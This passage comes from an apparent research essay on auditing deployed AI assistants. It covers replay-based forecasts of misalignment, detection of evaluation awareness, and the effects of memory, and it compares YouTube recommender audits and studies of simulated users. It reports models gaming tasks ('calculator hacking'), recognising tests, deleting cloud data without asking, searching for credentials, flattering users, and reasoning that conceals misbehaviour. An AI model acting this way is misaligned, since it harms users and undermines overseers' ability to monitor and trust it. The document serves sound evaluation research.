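The team later ran the automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, and the audit found the behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The team concludes that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and one success with a fairly common behaviour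 is weak evidence for that assumption.

The method can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

### The preregistration and its amendments

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

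After seeing the rates, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. They had miscalculated the estimates from Challenging Prompts and entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 in 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made Deployment Simulation look better than it was. For each stage, the table shows the number of categories in which Deployment Simulation scored better, and the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither method were really better.

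| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, real rates unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections, real rates known | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts from before the release did not clearly beat either method. The April forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but only with the faulty inputs. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmation, even though its p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered without mentioning that the team revised them after the release. The evidence that replay predicts rates better than OpenAI's older test is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

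### Why the largest errors came from the replay itself

A forecast can go wrong because users talk to the new model differently, or because the replay does not reproduce the product. After the release, the researchers could separate these two errors by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for GPT-5.4's failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then:

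r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the full error. In the first bracket, the model and the replay software are the same, so any difference comes from using the older conversations. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay environment. The two errors can offset each other, for example if one doubles the estimate and the other halves it.

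If the environment had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Older conversations can therefore explain only a small part of the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, and the environment must have lowered that estimate at least eightfold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the model ran on different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are another problem, because a web search run today may return different results than it did during the original conversation.

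Williams and colleagues find this encouraging because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. They sampled conversations from a long period, but now think that using only the most recent ones might have reduced the error from older conversations, because failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

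The factor of 2.5 comes from replaying a single reply with successive models in one family. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. A change to the memory system could make old conversations a much poorer guide, because it would alter what the model knows about the user before the conversation starts.

### Can a model tell that it is in a replay?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Replay should reduce this problem because the conversations are real. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations and comparing the results with real traffic and with traditional tests.

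| | Real traffic | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The replayed conversations looked no more like tests than real ones did. But these figures measure only how often each kind of conversation resembles a test, and a model that saw both a replay and its original might still be able to tell them apart. The check also used the same model for the original and the replay. In practice, a new model would read earlier replies written by an older one, and it might recognise that they weren't its own.

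The researchers compared real and simulated coding-agent sessions, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding tool. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. A judge was then shown the real and simulated continuations together and asked to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose the simulated one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

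OpenAI has since used the method for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It found 34 with Astra and 73 with Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

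The replay was easier to recognise here. The judge failed to identify the simulation in 42.6% of pairs. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this filter removes only tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and according to the same system card, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

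OpenAI gives more weight to the 42.6% than to the difference in awareness, because several models had produced the original traffic. Replaying Astra's own real tasks through Astra would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the replay. This question is becoming more pressing because OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

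### What the study leaves open about memory

Williams and colleagues never mention saved memory, either in the paper or in its appendices. They do list the traffic they excluded from the ChatGPT study:

- conversations of users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex
- conversations with file attachments

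Most ordinary ChatGPT conversations with memory on could therefore have been in the sample, but the replayed input may not have included the memories. The paper describes that input as the conversation up to the chosen message. The original input may also have contained a profile like the one Khemani extracted, and the replay could have kept it. But the team removed account identifiers and identifying information before using the data. Without the account, the replay presumably could not look up the user's memory again, and removing personal details may have changed any remembered facts still in the text.

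If the replay left memory out, the forecasts describe ChatGPT without memory and the real rates describe it with memory. In the error split, the difference would count as a fault in the environment. In the earlier example with the badly affected 2%, a replay without memory would give an estimate about five times too low. Most of OpenAI's errors were much smaller than that. One of the larger ones was for emotional reliance, where the assistant encourages unhealthy dependence. The forecast was 10.6 in 100,000 and the real rate was 32.1. An assistant that remembers a lonely user might well encourage more dependence, but other faults in the replay could have had the same effect, and the forecast for self-harm was too high rather than too low.

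If the judge is given only the conversation, it will miss answers that are harmful only for that user. It would miss them in both the replay and the real traffic, so the forecast would look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates of harmful answers were both too low.

The study also counts answers rather than users. Removing the account identifiers makes it hard to group conversations by person, so the results cannot show whether most failures come from a few users or whether a person's risk grows over months.

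The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports one test that involves information from earlier conversations. OpenAI ran difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and Astra improved on earlier models in all of these tests. The test does not measure whether the ordinary facts and summaries in a user's memory make harmful answers more likely.

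### Changing one fact about the user

OpenAI's 2024 study First-Person Fairness suggests how a replay could measure the effect of memory. OpenAI changed only the user's name, one of the simplest things an assistant can remember, and compared the chatbot's answers. Any consistent difference between the answers must therefore come from the name.

A company could do the same with a user's whole memory. It would replay each message once with the retrieved memories r and once with none, then calculate:

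Δ = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, rᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ∅)]

Replaying real conversations with and without the memory is the paired comparison from PS-Bench, applied to real users, memories and questions. It works best with the first message of a conversation, because the assistant may repeat what it remembers in later messages, and removing the memory would then no longer remove the information. The judge would need to see the memory even when the model under test does not.

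Replaying messages with and without memory would measure the effect of memory precisely. In the earlier example, 100,000 messages would produce about 498 harmful answers with memory and 100 without it. The estimated effect would be 0.40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 points either way. The company would not need to have randomized anything beforehand, or to take a useful feature away from a control group for months. It could also replay the messages with an irrelevant memory as a control.

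Replay can also produce several answers to the same message, which a log cannot provide. To find the badly affected users, however, the company would have to replay several messages per user and keep track of which ones came from the same user.

Testing the retrieval step is harder. If the company supplies the memories that the old system retrieved, it tests only how the new model uses them. To test what a new retrieval rule would pick, the company needs a snapshot of everything the assistant had stored about the user at that moment. A simulator like the one for Codex would be a poor substitute because it might invent plausible memories, and the test would then no longer be based entirely on a real user.

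### A version for outsiders

Outside auditors cannot normally get ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. Because both work at OpenAI, they could compare the rates of misalignment in these replies with the real rates in ChatGPT, which an outsider could not do.

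The estimates were fairly good on average. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models had the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual estimates could be much further off. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, the estimate would usually fall between about 1 and 110.

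Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the judge uses to recognise some kinds of dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning from the judge increased the average error for these kinds from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

WildChat did worst on failures connected with tools and long tasks. For the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to such work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Its conversations are old and mostly short. About 67% have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

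Anyone can use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Both methods may detect a general tendency to behave safely, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking.

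WildChat lacks the data a memory audit needs most, because its users were not talking to ChatGPT through accounts that had built up memories of them. A conversation with one or two messages also reveals little about the person who wrote it. An outsider could add a memory to each conversation before replaying it, but would have to invent the memory and guess what kind of person might have asked the question.

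## Whether invented users can stand in for real ones

Auditors invent a user whenever they write a memory into a test, open an account and play the role of someone else, or attach a memory to a public conversation. Their findings depend partly on how closely the invented user resembles the people who use the product. There is little evidence about how much this matters for assistants, because they have had memory for only a few years. The best-documented case is YouTube, where researchers have argued since 2019 about whether scripted viewers can show what happens to real ones, and have tried several study designs.

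### The dispute over YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's recommender led people to increasingly extreme videos because these kept them watching. YouTube said that recommendations produced 70% of viewing time. In 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, so studies of later years describe a different recommender from the one Tufekci criticised.

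Early audits followed YouTube's recommendations without a viewer. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), for example, ran simulations on a map of which recommendations led where. In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) sorted 816 political channels by viewpoint and collected the recommendations YouTube showed next to their videos. They found that the recommendations favoured mainstream media and cable news over independent channels, and rejected as false the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers.

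They had collected the recommendations through an anonymous account that had never watched anything. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had spent a year studying the subject with his students, objected that this made the design useless for the question. Tubefilter (2019) explains that without a viewing history, YouTube could not have led this viewer gradually towards anything. Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization* quotes Tufekci's reply, which began "LOL to anyone pretending to study recommendation algorithms without being logged in".

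Ledwich and Zaitsev acknowledged the limitation in their paper, but they expected no drastic difference for logged-in users. YouTube's engineers had published a description of the recommender, and it seemed odd to run very different systems for the two groups. They later added that conspiracy theorists were complaining about losing traffic to Fox News. Those complaints support their finding about where recommendations pointed, but are weak evidence about any one person's path. McCann's *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* suggested a fair compromise, presenting the paper as a study of people new to YouTube with no viewing history.

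For *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues gave 100,000 automated browser profiles a viewing history. Each profile watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds per video. It then recorded its YouTube homepage and followed the "up next" suggestion 20 times.

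History clearly affected the homepage, where the first video was very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing profiles and very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing ones. But following the recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing profiles and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right-wing ones. Channels that earlier researchers had classed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth.

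Even so, 36% of the profiles met at least one such channel, mostly because of the study's design. If 2% of recommendations are problematic and a program follows 20 in a row, it has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98^20) of meeting at least one. A person who stops after three videos has a 6% chance. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click, so their figures apply to someone who always follows YouTube's recommendations.

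A year earlier, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) had drawn a stronger conclusion from the same experiment. Their preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". That claim was based on shifts of 0.06 on the left and 0.05 on the right, slightly larger than in the published version but still small. Without real users for comparison, it was hard to tell how large a shift had to be to matter.

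Audits that use trained programs can also produce conflicting results. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing bias, while *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reached the opposite conclusion using 360 bots. Those bots had their own Google accounts, whereas Haroon and colleagues' 100,000 profiles were not logged in and YouTube recognised them only by their cookies. The studies also used different political categories. Any of these choices could have affected the result, and we can't tell from either set of programs which choice is closer to real use.

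### What real viewers watched

Panel studies avoid these choices by recording real people. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, a 2021 University of Pennsylvania study led by Homa Hosseinmardi, compared people's political viewing on YouTube with what they read and watched elsewhere. If YouTube were radicalizing them, they should have consumed more radical material there than on other sites. Instead, what they consumed on and off YouTube was strongly correlated, which suggested that people mostly brought existing tastes to YouTube.

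The data in that study didn't show what YouTube had recommended. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded recommendations with a browser extension that saved each video page 1,181 Americans visited, for a median of 133 days in 2020. A small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. They often subscribed to these channels or arrived through links on other sites. Only 3% of people who subscribed to none of these channels watched a video from one after a recommendation.

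Chen and colleagues treat their figures as a lower limit and point out that YouTube may have radicalized susceptible people before 2019. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* raises the related objection that recommendations may have introduced viewers to these channels before they subscribed.

Real users are also hard to recruit, especially the ones who matter most. Chen and colleagues drew their participants from a survey of 4,000 people. The extension was installed by 39% of the 2,000 people in the survey's nationally representative part, but by fewer than 10% of the 1,000 added for their high resentment. Weighting can correct for the number of highly resentful people in the sample, but it cannot show whether those who agreed to take part behave like those who refused.

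### Copying a real viewer

Trained programs showed where the recommender could lead, and panels showed where people went. Neither showed whether relying on the recommender made a particular person's viewing more extreme than it would otherwise have been. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to answer this:

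1. The researchers took a sequence of 120 videos that a real person had watched, from a panel of 87,988 Americans run by the ratings company Nielsen.
2. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account with an empty viewing history, watched the first 60 videos. YouTube then had the same viewing history for all four.
3. One bot, the control, watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched.
4. The other three stopped copying the person and followed a rule for 60 videos. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, another picked at random from the first 30 suggestions there, and the last picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
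5. The researchers gave every video a partisanship score based on its channel and compared the control with the other bots.

If y_person is the control's score and y_rule is the score of a bot following a rule, the quantity of interest is:

gap = y_person − y_rule

A positive gap means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have chosen for them, while a negative gap would mean the recommender was pushing them towards partisan material.

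The gap was positive on average for all three rules. It was small for people who watched mainly centrist videos and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003 points. Other things being equal, 20 more would widen it by about 0.04 to 0.06 points, or half to three quarters of the standard deviation of the partisanship scores (0.08). The recommender was therefore a clearly moderating influence for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

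Far-right viewers supplied only about 1% of the recorded histories, but the researchers took 93 of their 125 test cases from this group, then weighted the group back down in the analysis. Bots can copy rare histories like these from a panel as often as necessary, and the panel members don't have to do anything more.

In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing pattern. After they had watched about 30 videos, far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the sidebar, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. An auditor could similarly measure how long an outdated fact about a user continues to affect an assistant's answers.

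| Design | Viewing history | Who chooses the next video | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous account | None | Nobody | What YouTube offers a newcomer |
| Trained profiles | Invented | A rule | Where the recommender leads someone who always follows it |
| Panel | Real | The person | What people watch |
| Counterfactual bots | Copied from a real person | The person's record or a rule | How the two paths differ for the same person |

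Using real accounts is not enough to compare scripted behavior with what users do on their own. Marginal Revolution's *Further results on YouTube radicalization* (2022) describes a study in which real users, logged in to their own accounts, clicked through 20 sets of recommendations according to instructions. Their histories were real, but the study had no record of what they would have watched without the instructions.

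The counterfactual bots have limits too. The control's path includes videos that the person found through recommendations, so it does not show what they would have watched if YouTube had no recommender. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers. The results also apply only to the period after YouTube's 2019 changes. Even so, the results moved the debate away from the algorithm as the sole cause of extremism on the site. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), for instance, treats it as a product of both what viewers want and what creators gain by supplying it.

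### When the two kinds of user favour different remedies

Audits with invented users can also lead to different fixes than audits with real ones. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had programs watch 40 videos on one topic and then try to remove that topic from the homepage. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average.

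An earlier field experiment had favoured a different button, "Don't recommend channel", which produced the suggestions least like the rejected ones. Real users had installed an extension whose "Stop Recommending" button pressed a randomly assigned YouTube button in the background. Liu and colleagues note that these users could reject videos on any topic, go on watching similar ones and press YouTube's other buttons. The programs did none of this, so they isolated the effect of each button on a chosen topic. The field experiment came closer to measuring the benefit people would get in practice.

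Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults, and 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. An assistant's setting for deleting memories could likewise work perfectly in a test, where an invented user always knows where to find it, but protect few real people.

### Thirteen questions to 800 real users

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) provides the most direct comparison for assistants. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted 13 questions into new chats and copied the answers into a survey.

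Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, such as films, restaurants or university subjects. Two came from a test of medical knowledge and two from a test of moral judgement. Wang and colleagues put the same questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the companies' programming interfaces. They did this once without memory and then with three kinds of simulated context:

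- **History:** a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, the public collection of real chats.
- **Retrieval:** one of the WildChat conversations most similar to the question.
- **Profile:** a short invented description, such as a mayor who wants to improve public health in a village, with five further sentences about the person.

Recommendations to real users varied more than those in the stateless test on all nine questions and by all three measures. When asked to name companies the user might like, the models included Tesla in 93% of stateless answers but in 35% of answers to real users. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. An auditor relying on the stateless test would have thought that almost everyone received the same advice.

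On the recommendation questions, Profile tended to produce more variety than real accounts did, while History and Retrieval produced less. On one of the medical questions, real users received all four possible answers. Only Profile covered a similar range, but its answers were correct more often than those given to real users. Because Profile exaggerated the variety of recommendations and understated the variety of mistakes, changing the length of its descriptions might improve one and worsen the other.

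Some of the exaggeration may come from how the researchers built the profiles. They joined a random description from one collection to random sentences from another, so the mayor could also be a retired grandfather of eight. Every simulated user also had a vivid profile, whereas some of the real users in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* had no saved memories.

Similar variety does not mean similar answers, either. One of the measures was entropy:

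H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is option j's share of all recommendations. The formula doesn't account for what the options are. If 35% of real users were told to consider Tesla and 35% of simulated users were told to consider Nintendo, with everything else equal, both groups would have the same entropy. Wang and colleagues therefore consider profiles promising only if researchers can match the distribution of answers as well as its spread.

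They also ran 514 knowledge questions with ten simulated History users and ten simulated Profile users. Scores varied more between these users than between repeated stateless runs, by an amount comparable to the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. With Gemini, every simulated user scored lower than every stateless run. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one of the ten History users an answer that it had not given in any of ten stateless runs. But another ten stateless runs would also have produced some new answers, so context cannot account for all of the 23%. No real users took part in this test because of the cost.

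The field test does not prove that memory caused the whole difference between the answers real users received and those in the stateless test. Real users went through the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, where hidden instructions and the user's location can also change an answer. Asking the same questions from new accounts on those websites would have separated the effect of memory from the effect of the product. Only half of the 1,606 people who began the survey finished it, and some dropped out because they did not want to create or log in to an account. Four of the 32 usable chat links that were checked contained earlier conversation, although the instructions required a new chat for each question.

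The study shows that tests with invented users can miss how answers vary. It doesn't show how often they miss a dangerous answer, because none of its 13 questions invited a harmful one.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a topic closer to safety in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked American students to use a chatbot built for the study for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini. After two weeks, 38 people had completed every part of the study, averaging 90 messages and about 34,000 tokens of conversation each.

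The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with a participant's conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had condensed from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points:

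| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Jain and colleagues also tried conversations that belonged to no user, joining machine-written chats about facts and writing tasks until they were as long as a participant's history. Sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini (compared with 4 for participants' own conversations), 9 in Gemini (compared with 12) and 15 in Llama (compared with 25). For GPT 4.1 Mini, the personal content of the conversations had no visible effect beyond adding text to the input. An auditor could have found the increase with an invented user, but might have wrongly attributed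 it to something in that user's life.

Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced gibberish with 55% of the machine-written contexts and 38% of the real ones, and the researchers excluded those cases.

The large increases in sycophancy with memory profiles are harder to interpret, because the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts in the profile. Auditors could test this by pairing each participant's question with another participant's profile and keeping the instruction the same. If sycophancy rose just as much, they could measure it with almost any plausible profile. A smaller rise would mean they need profiles that suit the person asking.

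The results were different for politics. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain policies on ten subjects, with and without the participant's conversations. Participants then rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. But explanations moved towards a participant's views when the model had inferred those views, by about a quarter to half a point when its guess was very accurate. Claude's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of participants, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%.

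An audit with invented users could easily overstate this effect. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's invented users stated their positions on guns and abortion outright, while many of the students had given the models little information about their politics. The average effect on real users depends on how often people reveal their politics in ordinary use, and an auditor cannot learn that from personas written to reveal them.

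The study is also limited because its participants were all students, it used one long conversation instead of many separate chats, and the researchers had no access to the commercial systems, so they built the memory profiles themselves. Jain and colleagues think the most realistic estimates may come from users asking assistants test questions in their own accounts, as Wang and colleagues' participants did.

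### Where invented users are enough

An auditor needs only one invented user to show that a failure can happen, as long as that user's history could belong to a real person. If an assistant recommends a strict diet to an invented user who has mentioned an eating disorder, the developer has reason to investigate, however many real users are in that position. Invented users are also enough to check a fix, provided the auditor tests it on several different ones.

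If an audit with invented users finds no problems, it shows only that the assistant was safe for those users. Real users at risk may have histories that nobody thought to invent.

Estimating how common a failure is requires real data. Suppose an auditor divides users into types, and let f_g be the failure rate for type g and w_g that type's share of all users. The overall rate is:

F = Σ w_g f_g

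An auditor can measure the failure rates f_g with invented users but has to get the shares w_g from real ones. In the earlier product, 2% of users have a failure rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of 0.1%. If the auditor invents 50 users of each type, the average failure rate is about 10%. Weighting the types by their real shares gives the correct rate of 0.5%.

The estimate will be wrong if the auditor misjudges either the share of users at risk or how those users behave. If the auditor believes that 4% of users are at risk instead of 2%, the estimate rises to 0.9%. It also rises to 0.9% if the share is right but the invented users are caricatures who fail 40% of the time. The auditor cannot tell from the total alone which mistake was made, so both need checking.

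### Calibrating invented users against real ones

Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers use their field data to check and adjust simulated users. To calibrate invented users for a safety audit, an auditor could start by having a panel of real users ask an assistant a set of questions from their own accounts. In the same week, the auditor would ask the same questions from invented accounts and from new accounts with no memory. The auditor would use the new accounts to estimate how much of any difference comes from the product itself.

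The auditor should compare the answers question by question. If p_real and p_inv are the shares of real and invented users who receive a particular kind of answer, the calibration error is the average of |p_inv − p_real| over the questions. Some of this error is due to chance. With 200 people in each group and a true share of 35%, two groups of real users would typically differ by about 4 percentage points. If invented users differ from real ones by no more than that, the auditor can't distinguish them from real users with a panel of this size. By comparison, the stateless test's figure for Tesla was off by 58 points.

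The auditor would use some of the questions to adjust the invented users, for example by giving fewer of them detailed profiles, and the rest to test whether they match the panel of real users. If the auditor used the same questions for both, the invented users might match the panel only on those questions. The auditor should also check that memory changes the answers by the same amount for invented and real users, since two errors can cancel out in the overall rate.

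A panel of this size works for common behaviour, such as sycophancy, but not for rare failures. If 400 people each ask one question and 0.5% of answers are harmful, the panel should get about two harmful answers. If it got exactly two, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.1% to 1.8%. The panel should include about eight of the badly affected 2% if they are as willing to join as everyone else, but only about two if they are a quarter as willing. Chen and colleagues' recruitment figures show roughly that difference for resentful viewers.

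Ethics also limits what auditors can ask real participants to request from their own accounts. Asking for a dangerous diet or a method of self-harm could expose vulnerable people to the answer, and the request might remain in their assistant's memory. Auditors would therefore have to calibrate invented users mostly on harmless questions and assume, though nobody has yet tested this, that users who are realistic on those questions are also realistic on dangerous ones.

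The companies could supply much of the missing information. Wang and colleagues ask them to give researchers anonymized user profiles, or synthetic ones with the same distribution, and to explain how personalization works. Researchers could then get the shares w_g from these profiles without a panel, as long as any synthetic profiles preserve rare combinations of facts as well as common ones.

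## Whether a fixed history can stand in for one the assistant helped to shape

Suppose a man asks an assistant in January whether his colleagues undervalue him. The assistant flatters him and agrees. He returns with more grievances, the assistant saves to memory that his colleagues undervalue him, and in June he asks for help with an angry letter of resignation. A more candid assistant would have suggested in January that he ask his manager for feedback, and by June he might have wanted help with a new project instead. If an auditor tests the flattering assistant on the history he built with the candid one, the test will not include his request for help with the letter.

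A fixed history is a past conversation or memory that the model under test did not help to produce. Tests that supply written memories and tests that replay old conversations both use fixed histories. Using histories from real users doesn't remove the problem, because the assistant those users were talking to also shaped their histories.

Let d_A(s) be the share of situations of type s that arise after six months with assistant A, and h_B(s) the probability that assistant B gives a harmful answer in that situation. B's true failure rate after six months is Σ d_B(s) h_B(s), but an auditor who uses A's histories measures Σ d_A(s) h_B(s). The error is:

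Σ [d_B(s) − d_A(s)] h_B(s)

Suppose an audit tests assistant B on histories that users built up with assistant A. The resulting error in B's measured safety is zero if both assistants lead users into the same situations, or if B is equally safe in all of them. The error is largest when B leads users into the situations it handles worst.

### Live and fixed histories in AMemGym

*AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of history directly. It uses 20 simulated users, played by GPT-4.1. Each user has a set of facts, such as their level of experience in something, and invented life events change these facts on a schedule over ten periods. The user brings up the current facts in conversation. After each period, the assistant answers ten questions whose correct answers depend on the current facts.

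The memory score is 0 if the assistant does no better than guessing and 1 if it does as well as it would with the facts supplied. To diagnose a wrong answer, the researchers ask the assistant for each fact it needed. If it can state them all, the failure was in using them. If it can't, they check whether it could state the missing fact just after the user mentioned it. If it could, the failure was in reading the memory. Otherwise, the failure was in writing it. Write and read failures both increased as the conversations grew longer.

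In the fixed version, every system received the conversations GPT-4.1 had held with the simulated users but wrote its own memories from them. The table shows some of the scores, each ranked among either ten memory designs or eight models without added memory software.

| System | Live score | Fixed score | Rank, live to fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted memories, 30 retrieved | 0.291 | 0.253 | 1 to 4 |
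| Extracted memories, 10 retrieved | 0.275 | 0.273 | 3 to 1 |
| Extracted memories, 50 retrieved | 0.251 | 0.248 | 6 to 5 |
| Search over the raw conversations | 0.227 | 0.241 | 8 to 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.336 | 0.339 | 1 to 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.269 | 0.204 | 3 to 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 5 to 3 |

A developer who relied on the fixed test would have set the system to retrieve 10 memories instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues conclude that memory designs need live tests, while fixed histories are usually good enough for comparing models. But the average gap between live and fixed scores was slightly larger for the models (0.018) than for the memory designs (0.014). The designs changed rank more often than the models mainly because their scores were closer together, and with only 20 users, some of those changes could be due to chance. GPT-4.1's live and fixed scores match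 because the fixed conversations were its own.

AMemGym also leaves out most of the loop in the January example. The life events and the message that opens each session are fixed in advance, so nothing the assistant says can make a user resign. The scores measure recall, not safety. The experiment therefore shows that fixed histories can mislead even when the assistant influences only what follows the opening message in each session.

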